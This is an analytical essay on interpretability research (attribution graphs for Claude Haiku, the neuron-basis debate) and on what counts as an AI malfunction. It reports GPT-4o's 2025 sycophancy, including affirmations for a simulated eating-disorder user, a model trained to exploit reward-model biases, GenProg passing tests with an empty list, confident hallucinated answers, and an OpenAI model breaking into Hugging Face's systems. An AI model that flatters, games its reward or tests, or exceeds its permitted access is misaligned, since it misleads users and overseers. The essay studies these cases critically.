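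When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before and no sign of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process. The makers did not know how their model added and could not find out by asking it.

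The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in text without sums. One example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year, 1995. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

### Planning a rhyme

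Haiku also completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it" by writing "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model, which produces one word at a time, to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

These features affected the whole line. They made the model more likely to write "like", which leads naturally to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The change worked only if they made it at the line break. In 25 other poems, they activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70 percent of cases.

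The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model, Haiku, may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words, but the interventions are good evidence that the model sometimes does plan. Gradient descent has no foresight, but it can apparently produce a network that prepares for words it has not yet written, much as natural selection produced animals that plan.

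### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The researchers present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample.

Attention causes many of the failures. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. They asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that this choice came from a feature for text that follows "(B)". It left out the interesting part, which is how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

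The transcoder's errors can hide just as much of the computation. When someone asked for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were errors that nobody could interpret. The graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are on by default and switch off when it recognises a famous name. To explain why it made something up, researchers may need to know why those features were off.

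Even a readable graph may describe the replacement model better than the original model. In tests across many prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. But when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later and diverged over later layers. The transcoder can also merge a chain of repeated steps into a single feature, which makes the graph easier to follow but hides steps that the original model may take.

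These gaps matter most to people who want to use the method to check whether a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence of safety, because there is a good chance they would have missed the relevant computation.

### The dispute over neurons

Much of this effort depends on the assumption that neurons are too tangled to use directly. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did substantially worse than transcoder features in their comparisons. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders, an older kind of second network. The paper used neurons to trace circuits without training a substitute for the model.

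In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that researchers had largely misread neural networks as tangled. He had helped establish the older view while at OpenAI. The most famous example from there was a neuron in a vision network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the new explanation in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

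Cammarata thinks a neuron usually comes to detect related things rather than unrelated ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a "pole". From preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, the essay estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the other 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

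Cammarata warns that the new figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single thing. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to steam engines and other voyages, which a strict judge could count as several things.

In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported work at Anthropic that examined what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it active. For example, one neuron in a small Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons,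 as earlier researchers had thought, but that the neurons involved generally represent related concepts.

The same month, Goodfire published its own measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The team studied a Qwen model that sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activity in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The team accepts that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

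inneratom-ai (2026) soon replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The group measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about 20-fold, from about 14,000 to 286,000. The group also points out that Tigges and colleagues did not touch an expert that is always on. With that expert counted, the Qwen model had kept about 18 percent of its active neurons, not 7.8 percent.

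Both sets of measurements can be right. People may be able to read most neurons one by one and still be unable to follow how 286,000 of them produce the next word. The main weakness in the more enthusiastic reactions to Cammarata's essay seems to be that they overlook this difference, and Cammarata acknowledges that some readers took the essay too far. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that other researchers were much less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. The essay does make a good case that tracing does not always require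 a second trained network, and doing without one would remove a source of error.

### What would count as understanding

Nanda had already become less ambitious about how much researchers could understand. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, describes how Nanda's team at DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole networks. The team recommends choosing a measurable task related to safety, trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and developing more complex ones only if these fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model could tell that people were testing it. Adding a direction to the model's activity had worked better there than complex methods. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarised Nanda's view of the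 field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

Critics worry that this approach will crowd out other research. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, and suggests that people can rarely plan the most important breakthroughs from their expected uses. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers have to beat simpler methods on a measured task, work that scores well will survive whether or not it explains anything.

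The two sides want different things from an explanation, so no single standard will suit both. A few successful interventions are enough to show that a model sometimes plans its rhymes. To show that it never plans to deceive anyone, researchers would need some assurance that they had not missed a mechanism, and a method that works on a quarter of prompts cannot provide that. A developer who only wants to reduce some unwanted behaviour may need neither kind of evidence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though those classifiers do not explain how the model works.

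A readable label for a learned feature is weak evidence that researchers understand it, because people can find patterns in almost anything. The usual summary scores for features often fail to distinguish a trained network from one with random weights, so researchers need to compare their results against a random network. Using the label to predict when the feature will be active is a better test, but its difficulty depends on which passages the test includes. Telling a passage about ships from random text is much easier than telling it from a passage about trains.

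Tigges and colleagues also tried a stricter test. They removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then inserted the activity that a judge model had estimated from the neuron's description alone. For strong activity, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a substitution could repair. A description that passes this test contains much of the information that the rest of the network uses from the neuron. Ideally, the test would cover all the parts at once, because small errors in many descriptions could add up, as they do across the layers of a replacement model.

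Some newer methods do not trace every step. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe a technique from Anthropic that lists the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, including ones that never appear in its answer. It measures how small changes in a layer's numbers would affect later output, and averages this over many positions in text. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey announced a version that groups similar patterns of activity and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. This version more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. For the question about Dallas, such a tool might reveal "Texas", but researchers would still need to intervene in the model to learn whether the answer depended on it.

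### The comparison with biology

People who study neural networks can record all the activity in a network, make exact copies, and repeat an experiment with one thing changed. Lindsey and colleagues could test what Haiku would have written if "rabbit" had been less active at one line break and everything else had been the same. Biologists cannot rerun an animal's behavior this way. But this work requires access to the network's parameters. Anthropic has not published Haiku's, so outsiders cannot repeat these interventions on it, whereas anyone can check the claims about Qwen and Gemma.

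Both fields lack a design document for what they study, and better access has not solved that problem. The neuroscientists who jammed transistors on a simulated chip had almost perfect access and still faced it. Lindsey and colleagues avoid starting from guesses about how the model works, because they expect models to contain mechanisms that nobody would think of. They say that with a good graph, a trained person can spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two. They still rely on guesses when they label and group the features, but they make those guesses later than a biologist who designs an experiment around a suspected function.

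Biologists have the advantage of knowing what many of an organism's parts are. Lindsey and colleagues liken features to cells, but warn that features, unlike cells, are not well defined. A cell has a membrane however biologists study it, but the set of features changes with the size of the transcoder or the value of λ. Circuits have even less definite boundaries. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) began with a Darwinian picture in which circuits compete to survive gradient descent, but came to think that this picture assumes an answer to the hardest question, where one circuit ends and another begins. One suggestion in the essay is to look for parts that training keeps or removes together.

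If Cammarata is right, neurons could partly fill this gap, since the architecture determines what counts as a neuron before anyone interprets it. That would bring the study of networks closer to anatomy. Researchers would still have to work out which neurons belong together in a mechanism, just as anatomists have to work out which cells belong to an organ.

### What a mechanism is for

In Haiku's graphs, the "Dallas" features promote "Austin" both directly and through "Texas". Biologists know this pattern of connections well, and *E. coli* has a circuit with the same pattern that filters out brief signals. Haiku computes each token in a single pass through its layers, so it has no such signals to filter out. The same pattern can do different jobs in different systems, and in some it may do no particular job.

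Lindsey and colleagues also found features in Haiku's late layers with a clear effect but an uncertain purpose. One is active when the model is about to answer "Austin" and makes that answer less likely. The researchers suspect that such features keep the model from being too confident, which would make sense because the training loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. They are also unsure why these features are so common.

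The feature for endings of 6 and 9 helps the model add, in both sums and citations. If its purpose is whatever use caused it to persist through training, researchers cannot tell from the finished model whether arithmetic exercises, tables or journal references mattered most. They would have to examine the training data and copies of the model saved during training, and they might find that no single use explains the feature.

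In one case the researchers did know what training had rewarded. They examined a model that had been specially trained to satisfy the known biases of reward models (programs that score answers during post-training), one of which favoured chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, it answered "Chocolate". In the graph, this answer came mainly from features for recipes in general, including some for herbs, and only weakly from features for the biases themselves, although suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". The graph doesn't settle whether "Chocolate" was an error, since it is poor cooking advice but also the behaviour the model was trained to produce.

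## ChatGPT's flattery and whose intentions define a malfunction

The model that recommended chocolate for soup was an experiment, but a similar puzzle arose in a product in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, based partly on users' ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called the incident an "AI personality bug". But the model seems to have done what its training rewarded, so showing that it malfunctioned takes some argument.

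### The April 2025 update

OpenAI published two accounts of the flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is short and attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May and describes the training and the tests.

OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good responses, then has it write its own. OpenAI scores these with several reward signals, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a response is correct and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who noted that the company had not used such an additional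 reward before. Lowe thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

An invented example shows how an extra signal can change what training favours. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer gets 0.8 from the main reward signal and 0.5 from the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

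candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

Training favours the candid answer when w is below one third and the flattering answer when w is above it. OpenAI believes that something like this happened. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and used fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

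The usual tests did not reveal the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and launched the update.

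The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

The model flattered people, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a case from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

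Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as ones that may exploit the quirks of the people who rate them instead of giving better answers. This assumes that some answers are better than others regardless of how people rate them, and anyone who thinks the update malfunctioned has to explain where that separate standard of quality comes from.

### Where functions come from

An artifact malfunctions only when it fails to do something it is supposed to do. People use stacks of plates to press water out of tofu, but a plate that is too light for this has nothing wrong with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts theories of artifact function by how much they depend on what people intend.

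Karen Neander's theory depends heavily on the designer's intentions. It holds that a designer gives an artifact its function by selecting it for some effect, and need only believe or hope that it will have that effect. OpenAI said that it had designed ChatGPT's personality to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values. A model that praises a bad plan is supportive in a way, but it is not useful, so on this theory the update malfunctioned. However, OpenAI chose the updated version over the earlier one because the users who tried it liked it. The update malfunctioned if the staff took this approval as a sign that the model was useful, but not if approval was what they wanted. OpenAI's accounts support the first reading, but outsiders have only the company's word for what its staff intended.

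Ruth Millikan relies more on history. In Millikan's theory, a direct proper function of a thing is an effect that led people or nature to reproduce earlier things of its kind. GPT-4o had such a history, since OpenAI had released five major updates to it in about a year, each building on what had worked. If the company kept earlier versions because they gave useful answers, the April version's function was to give useful answers. But if it also kept them because people enjoyed talking to them, pleasing people was a proper function too, and the April version performed it very well. Both are probably true, so history alone doesn't settle whether the April version malfunctioned.

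Millikan also allows for derived proper functions, which a new thing gets from whatever produced it. A chameleon may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has turned before. The shade has no history, but its function is camouflage because the mechanism that produced it exists to match the animal to its surroundings. Intentions work the same way. If you set out to make a can opener with a new design, it is supposed to open cans even if it never does.

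This gives the best reply to the argument that a model cannot malfunction by doing what its training rewarded. If a chameleon under a coloured lamp turns the wrong shade, its skin has responded to the light as it always does, but the colour still fails as camouflage. OpenAI used rewards to get a useful assistant. The ratings, like the lamplight, were a misleading signal, and the resulting model failed to be useful in the way OpenAI intended.

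ChatGPT as a whole could have malfunctioned even if its tendency to flatter performed its own function perfectly, just as a gear cut exactly to a mistaken drawing can jam a machine. One could argue that the tendency's function was to earn approval, because training strengthened it for doing so. But this stretches Millikan's theory, since gradient descent adjusts one network and does not reproduce anything.

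Robert Cummins defines a part's function without reference to history or intention, as what the part contributes to some ability of the system that contains it. Lindsey and colleagues described functions of this sort in Haiku when they found features that help it add. On this account, GPT-4o's flattery has a function when the ability being explained is winning approval, but it interferes with the model's ability to give advice. The account doesn't specify which ability the model ought to have. Critics have long complained that it therefore cannot explain malfunction, though the philosopher Paul Davies replies that historical theories do no better.

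Beth Preston distinguishes two kinds of function in artifacts. They have proper functions through their history of reproduction, as in Millikan's theory but without her derived proper functions, and "system functions" through the uses people find for them, such as holding potted plants. After the incident, OpenAI noted that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which they had done much less a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus for the company. Giving such advice seems to have started as a system function. It becomes a proper function if developers keep certain versions because they advise people well. In April 2025 it may have been somewhere in between, so it would be unclear whether a model that flattered someone into a rash decision had malfunctioned. That seems too lenient on the developer if it could have found out how people were using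 the model.

In Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas's account, designers work out a use plan, a series of steps for reaching a goal with an artifact. They need good grounds for thinking that the plan will work, and they have to communicate it to users. OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle, so it did not announce the update prominently, and its release notes included too little about the changes. People who were used to asking ChatGPT questions and taking its answers seriously kept doing so, although the model had become less suitable for this. OpenAI also lacked good grounds for thinking that the plan still worked, because it had no release test for sycophancy.

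This theory is the most useful of these to a developer because it identifies things OpenAI could have done differently. But Houkes and Vermaas want a claim about what an artifact is for to rest partly on knowledge of how its physical capacities produce the result. Nobody has much of that knowledge for a large language model. If tests of behaviour can take its place, a claim about what a model is for is only as secure as those tests.

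### Whether software can malfunction

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, argue that software malfunctions only in a narrow sense. They separate dysfunction, in which a thing cannot do its job or sometimes fails to, from misfunction, in which it may do its job but also has an unwelcome side effect. A camera that takes no pictures is dysfunctional. One manufacturer's gas range misfunctioned because it lacked an adequate heat shield, so it cooked food properly but tended to scorch the kitchen floor.

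We can tell that a camera is dysfunctional by comparing it with normal cameras of the same model. Floridi and colleagues think this comparison is impossible for software, because copies of a program differ only if the hardware fails. If a programmer means to write x × y but writes x + y, every copy adds, as the code specifies. Floridi and colleagues blame the design for this error and hold the designer responsible. Dewhurst similarly argues in *Mechanistic miscomputation* that a programmer's mistake cannot make a physically sound computing mechanism miscompute.

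They think a whole type of software can still misfunction if it has a harmful side effect that a comparable type would avoid. They add the comparison because some side effects are a normal part of doing the job. A car that squeals horribly is misfunctioning, because we know that cars do not have to make that noise, but we do not usually say the same of a petrol car that pollutes. They expect this to change as clean cars become common.

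The GPT-4o update fits this test well. The previous version did the same job with less flattery, and OpenAI could restore it within about a day, so the flattery was avoidable. However, someone first has to decide whether the flattery was a side effect. If ChatGPT's job is to hold a conversation, flattery is a side effect, like the scorched floor. If its job is to give sound advice, flattery is a failure at that job, and Floridi and colleagues would call it a design error.

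"Design error" describes the programmer's mistake, a mistyped symbol that another person could find and correct, better than it describes what happened at OpenAI. No one at OpenAI wrote an instruction to flatter. The nearest equivalent was the balance of reward signals, and the company's explanation of its role was an early assessment made after the launch.

*Can't Software Malfunction?* (de Haas and Houkes, 2025) rejects two assumptions behind the claim that software cannot malfunction. The first is that engineers have complete control over what a machine does through the software they write. In practice, software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. The second is that software is self-contained, but many people and other programs are involved in creating and running it. A program's performance can therefore get worse without a hardware failure or a design error.

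Both replies apply even more strongly to ChatGPT than to ordinary software, because engineers had not written the model's procedures and the behaviour users saw did not depend on its parameters alone. OpenAI reduced the flattery on Sunday night by changing the system prompt, and it found that memories of earlier conversations sometimes made it worse. Two people could use identical copies of the model and see noticeably different behaviour.

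### Objective, specification, user and law

To say that a trained network has malfunctioned, people have to agree on the standard it failed. The training objective is the easiest standard to state precisely, and the update presumably did well by it. People can use the objective to detect some failures, such as low scores on new questions, but not to tell whether the objective itself was a poor choice. When GenProg returned an empty list to pass its sorting tests, it satisfied the measure completely without sorting anything. OpenAI also changed its reward signals between versions, so if they were the only standard, the same flattering answer could have been a failure in March and a success in April.

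A developer's written specification avoids this problem. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, so the update failed by a standard that OpenAI had set for itself and published. But a company can rewrite its specification, and general wording leaves room for argument about when encouragement becomes flattery. A specification can also omit behaviour that nobody anticipated, such as GPT-2's ability to translate or the hostile responses of models trained to write insecure code.

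Whether ChatGPT malfunctioned also depends on what its users wanted. Maarten Franssen, whose definition Floridi and colleagues discuss, roughly defines a malfunctioning K as one whose features give a person who wants the result of K-ing a reason not to use it. Someone who wanted to know whether to invest in a business had a reason not to ask the April version of ChatGPT, but someone who wanted cheering up may not have. The same person can want both, and may press the thumbs-up button after a pleasant answer and regret the investment a month later. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

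Users' intentions alone cannot define a malfunction, though. A chatbot that refuses to help with a fraud fails to do what its user wants, but few people would call the refusal a malfunction.

European law combines the maker's purposes with what other people can reasonably expect. Under the EU's AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Ferrario explains that before a high-risk system goes on the market, an assessment sets this purpose and the requirements for working properly as a baseline. The provider then has to monitor whether the system still meets that baseline.

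A system's purpose affects which defects count. In one of Ferrario's examples, a vendor offers two airports face-recognition systems that are equally accurate, but charges much more for the faster one. The authorities reply that speed makes no difference to passengers who are queuing anyway, so the systems are equivalent for the intended use. By that reasoning, a small loss of speed would not be a fault in an airport, though it might be elsewhere. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to assess this way because people use it for so many things, and it does not automatically count as high-risk.

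The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, depends less on the maker's stated purpose. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider uses the maker could reasonably have foreseen. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The harm can include medically recognised damage to mental health.

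Under rules like these, a chatbot's reply to a person with an eating disorder could matter a great deal, while exaggerated praise for a poem would not. The directive therefore covers only dangerous failures. A model could violate its developer's specification by flattering every user and still not be defective in this legal sense.

### Confident false answers

The standards differ more over hallucination, the usual term for a language model's plausible but false statements. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

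They argue that pretraining would produce such errors even if every sentence in the training data were true. Their proof compares writing true sentences with the easier task of sorting true sentences from false ones. Any language model can serve as a sorter if we count a sentence as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Suppose we test it on a mixture in which half the sentences are valid and half are random errors. Then

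share of errors in what it writes ≥ 2 × share it sorts wrongly − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid sentences and E is the number of possible erroneous ones. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data, and pretraining tends to make it small. So a model that misclassifies 10 percent of birthday sentences as valid or erroneous should make errors in at least about 20 percent of the ones it writes.

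Birthdays follow no learnable pattern, so a model can reliably give someone's birthday only if it appeared in its training data, preferably more than once. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in that data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be wrong about at least 20 percent of birthdays.

False answers are still avoidable in a finished product. A program that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, although it would be a terrible predictor of text. Post-training could teach a model to give this answer at the right times, but Kalai and colleagues think that the usual tests discourage it. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model scores better on average by guessing, however unsure it is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the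 tenth gave partial credit at most.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and declining to answer earns 0. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 60 percent confident should decline, because its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3. At 95 percent confidence, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so the model should answer.

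*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind it, also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. In the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which gives results for a version of the test launched in October 2026, the lowest rate was 4 percent, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

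Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, at 79 percent. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it got about 12 percent wrong. That is more than half of the 21 percent it did not answer correctly. In September, on an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) had found that this share fell from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for its GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy.

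Such figures depend heavily on the measure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent in early versions of the page and 2 percent in a later one. Rates can differ partly because they use different denominators. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 51 wrong and declines 49, its rate is 51 percent by Artificial Analysis' definition, but 5.1 percent of its responses are false. The choice of questions can change the figure even more.

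Models differ in how often they guess, which helps to settle whether guessing is a malfunction. If every model guessed at the same rate, guessing might be an unwelcome effect of how the models work, like exhaust fumes from an engine. The Gemini results show that a large model can mostly avoid guessing, and OpenAI's improvement shows that a developer can reduce it without giving up right answers. A high rate of guessing therefore looks like a misfunction by Floridi and colleagues' test.

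The test also requires the alternatives to be comparably useful, and these may not be. A model can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent. A researcher who checks every answer might reasonably prefer the model that gets the most right, while a patient who cannot check might prefer one that declines to answer instead of guessing.

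The standards also differ on lucky guesses. If a model invents a birthday and happens to be right, the answer satisfies a user who wanted the date and earns a point on a test that scores only right and wrong answers. It would still fail a specification that requires the model to be honest about uncertainty. Before the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI had mostly used its hallucination tests to track progress. Afterwards, it promised to treat hallucination, like other behaviour problems, as a possible reason to block a launch.

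### Pandas and gibbons

Vision networks raised a similar question some years earlier. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a famous demonstration in which researchers changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. Such images are called adversarial examples, and most people took the networks' responses to them for plain errors.

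Work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 complicated this view. According to Buckner, they found that networks trained only on adversarial images could still classify ordinary photographs well. When they removed the subtle patterns responsible from the training images, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. The patterns were therefore useful for classification, though people could not see them. The network had followed its training objective and used real information, but it still failed anyone who wanted it to recognise a panda. Buckner adds that a useful pattern may come from the method rather than the world, as lens flare comes from a camera, so a pattern's predictive value does not settle whether a network should rely on it.

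### Who answers for a grown system

Calling a behavior a malfunction can suggest that only the machine is at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that nobody would blame a gun for a shooting, but blaming a computer is plausible enough to be tempting. Describing networks as grown could add to the temptation, because plants grow by themselves and a gardener can blame poor results on the weather.

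Salvaggio (2026), in *The System From Nowhere*, criticises a broader habit of treating AI as a "spontaneously emerging force". After an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, newspapers reported that OpenAI's models had gone rogue. Salvaggio points out that OpenAI had removed the model's cybersecurity restrictions and tested it on a machine with a live network connection. Salvaggio argues that people should first ask which human decisions optimised the model to behave as it did.

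That question has good answers for the GPT-4o update. People at OpenAI decided to reward thumbs-ups, combined several changes, had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model despite testers' doubts. Saying only that the model had grown sycophantic leaves this out, so the objection is a fair warning about how people use the word "grown".

It does not show that the word is wrong. OpenAI's staff chose the rewards, but they did not choose the flattery, which they had to discover in the finished model. Salvaggio says that a model's point of view accumulates through engineers' decisions. Those decisions do cause it, but the claim could suggest that the engineers also chose it. A company that deliberately built a flatterer to keep its users would deserve more blame than one that failed to notice it had made one, and an honest account should distinguish the two.

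People can also be responsible for releasing something whose details they did not control. A plant breeder does not choose every compound in a new variety of potato, but should make sure it is safe to eat before selling it. If anything, being unable to specify the details is a reason to test more. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and said that it was ultimately responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

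Responsibility is harder to assign when more people are involved. De Haas and Houkes say that there is often no single, clear answer to what failed in a piece of software or who could have anticipated it. OpenAI alone trained GPT-4o, wrote the system prompt and ran the service, and some of its staff had sensed a problem. With a model such as Llama, one group may publish the parameters, another fine-tune them and a third build the product. OpenAI could withdraw its update in a day because the model ran on computers it controlled. A developer that publishes its parameters cannot take back downloaded copies, so most of its chances to prevent harm come before the release.
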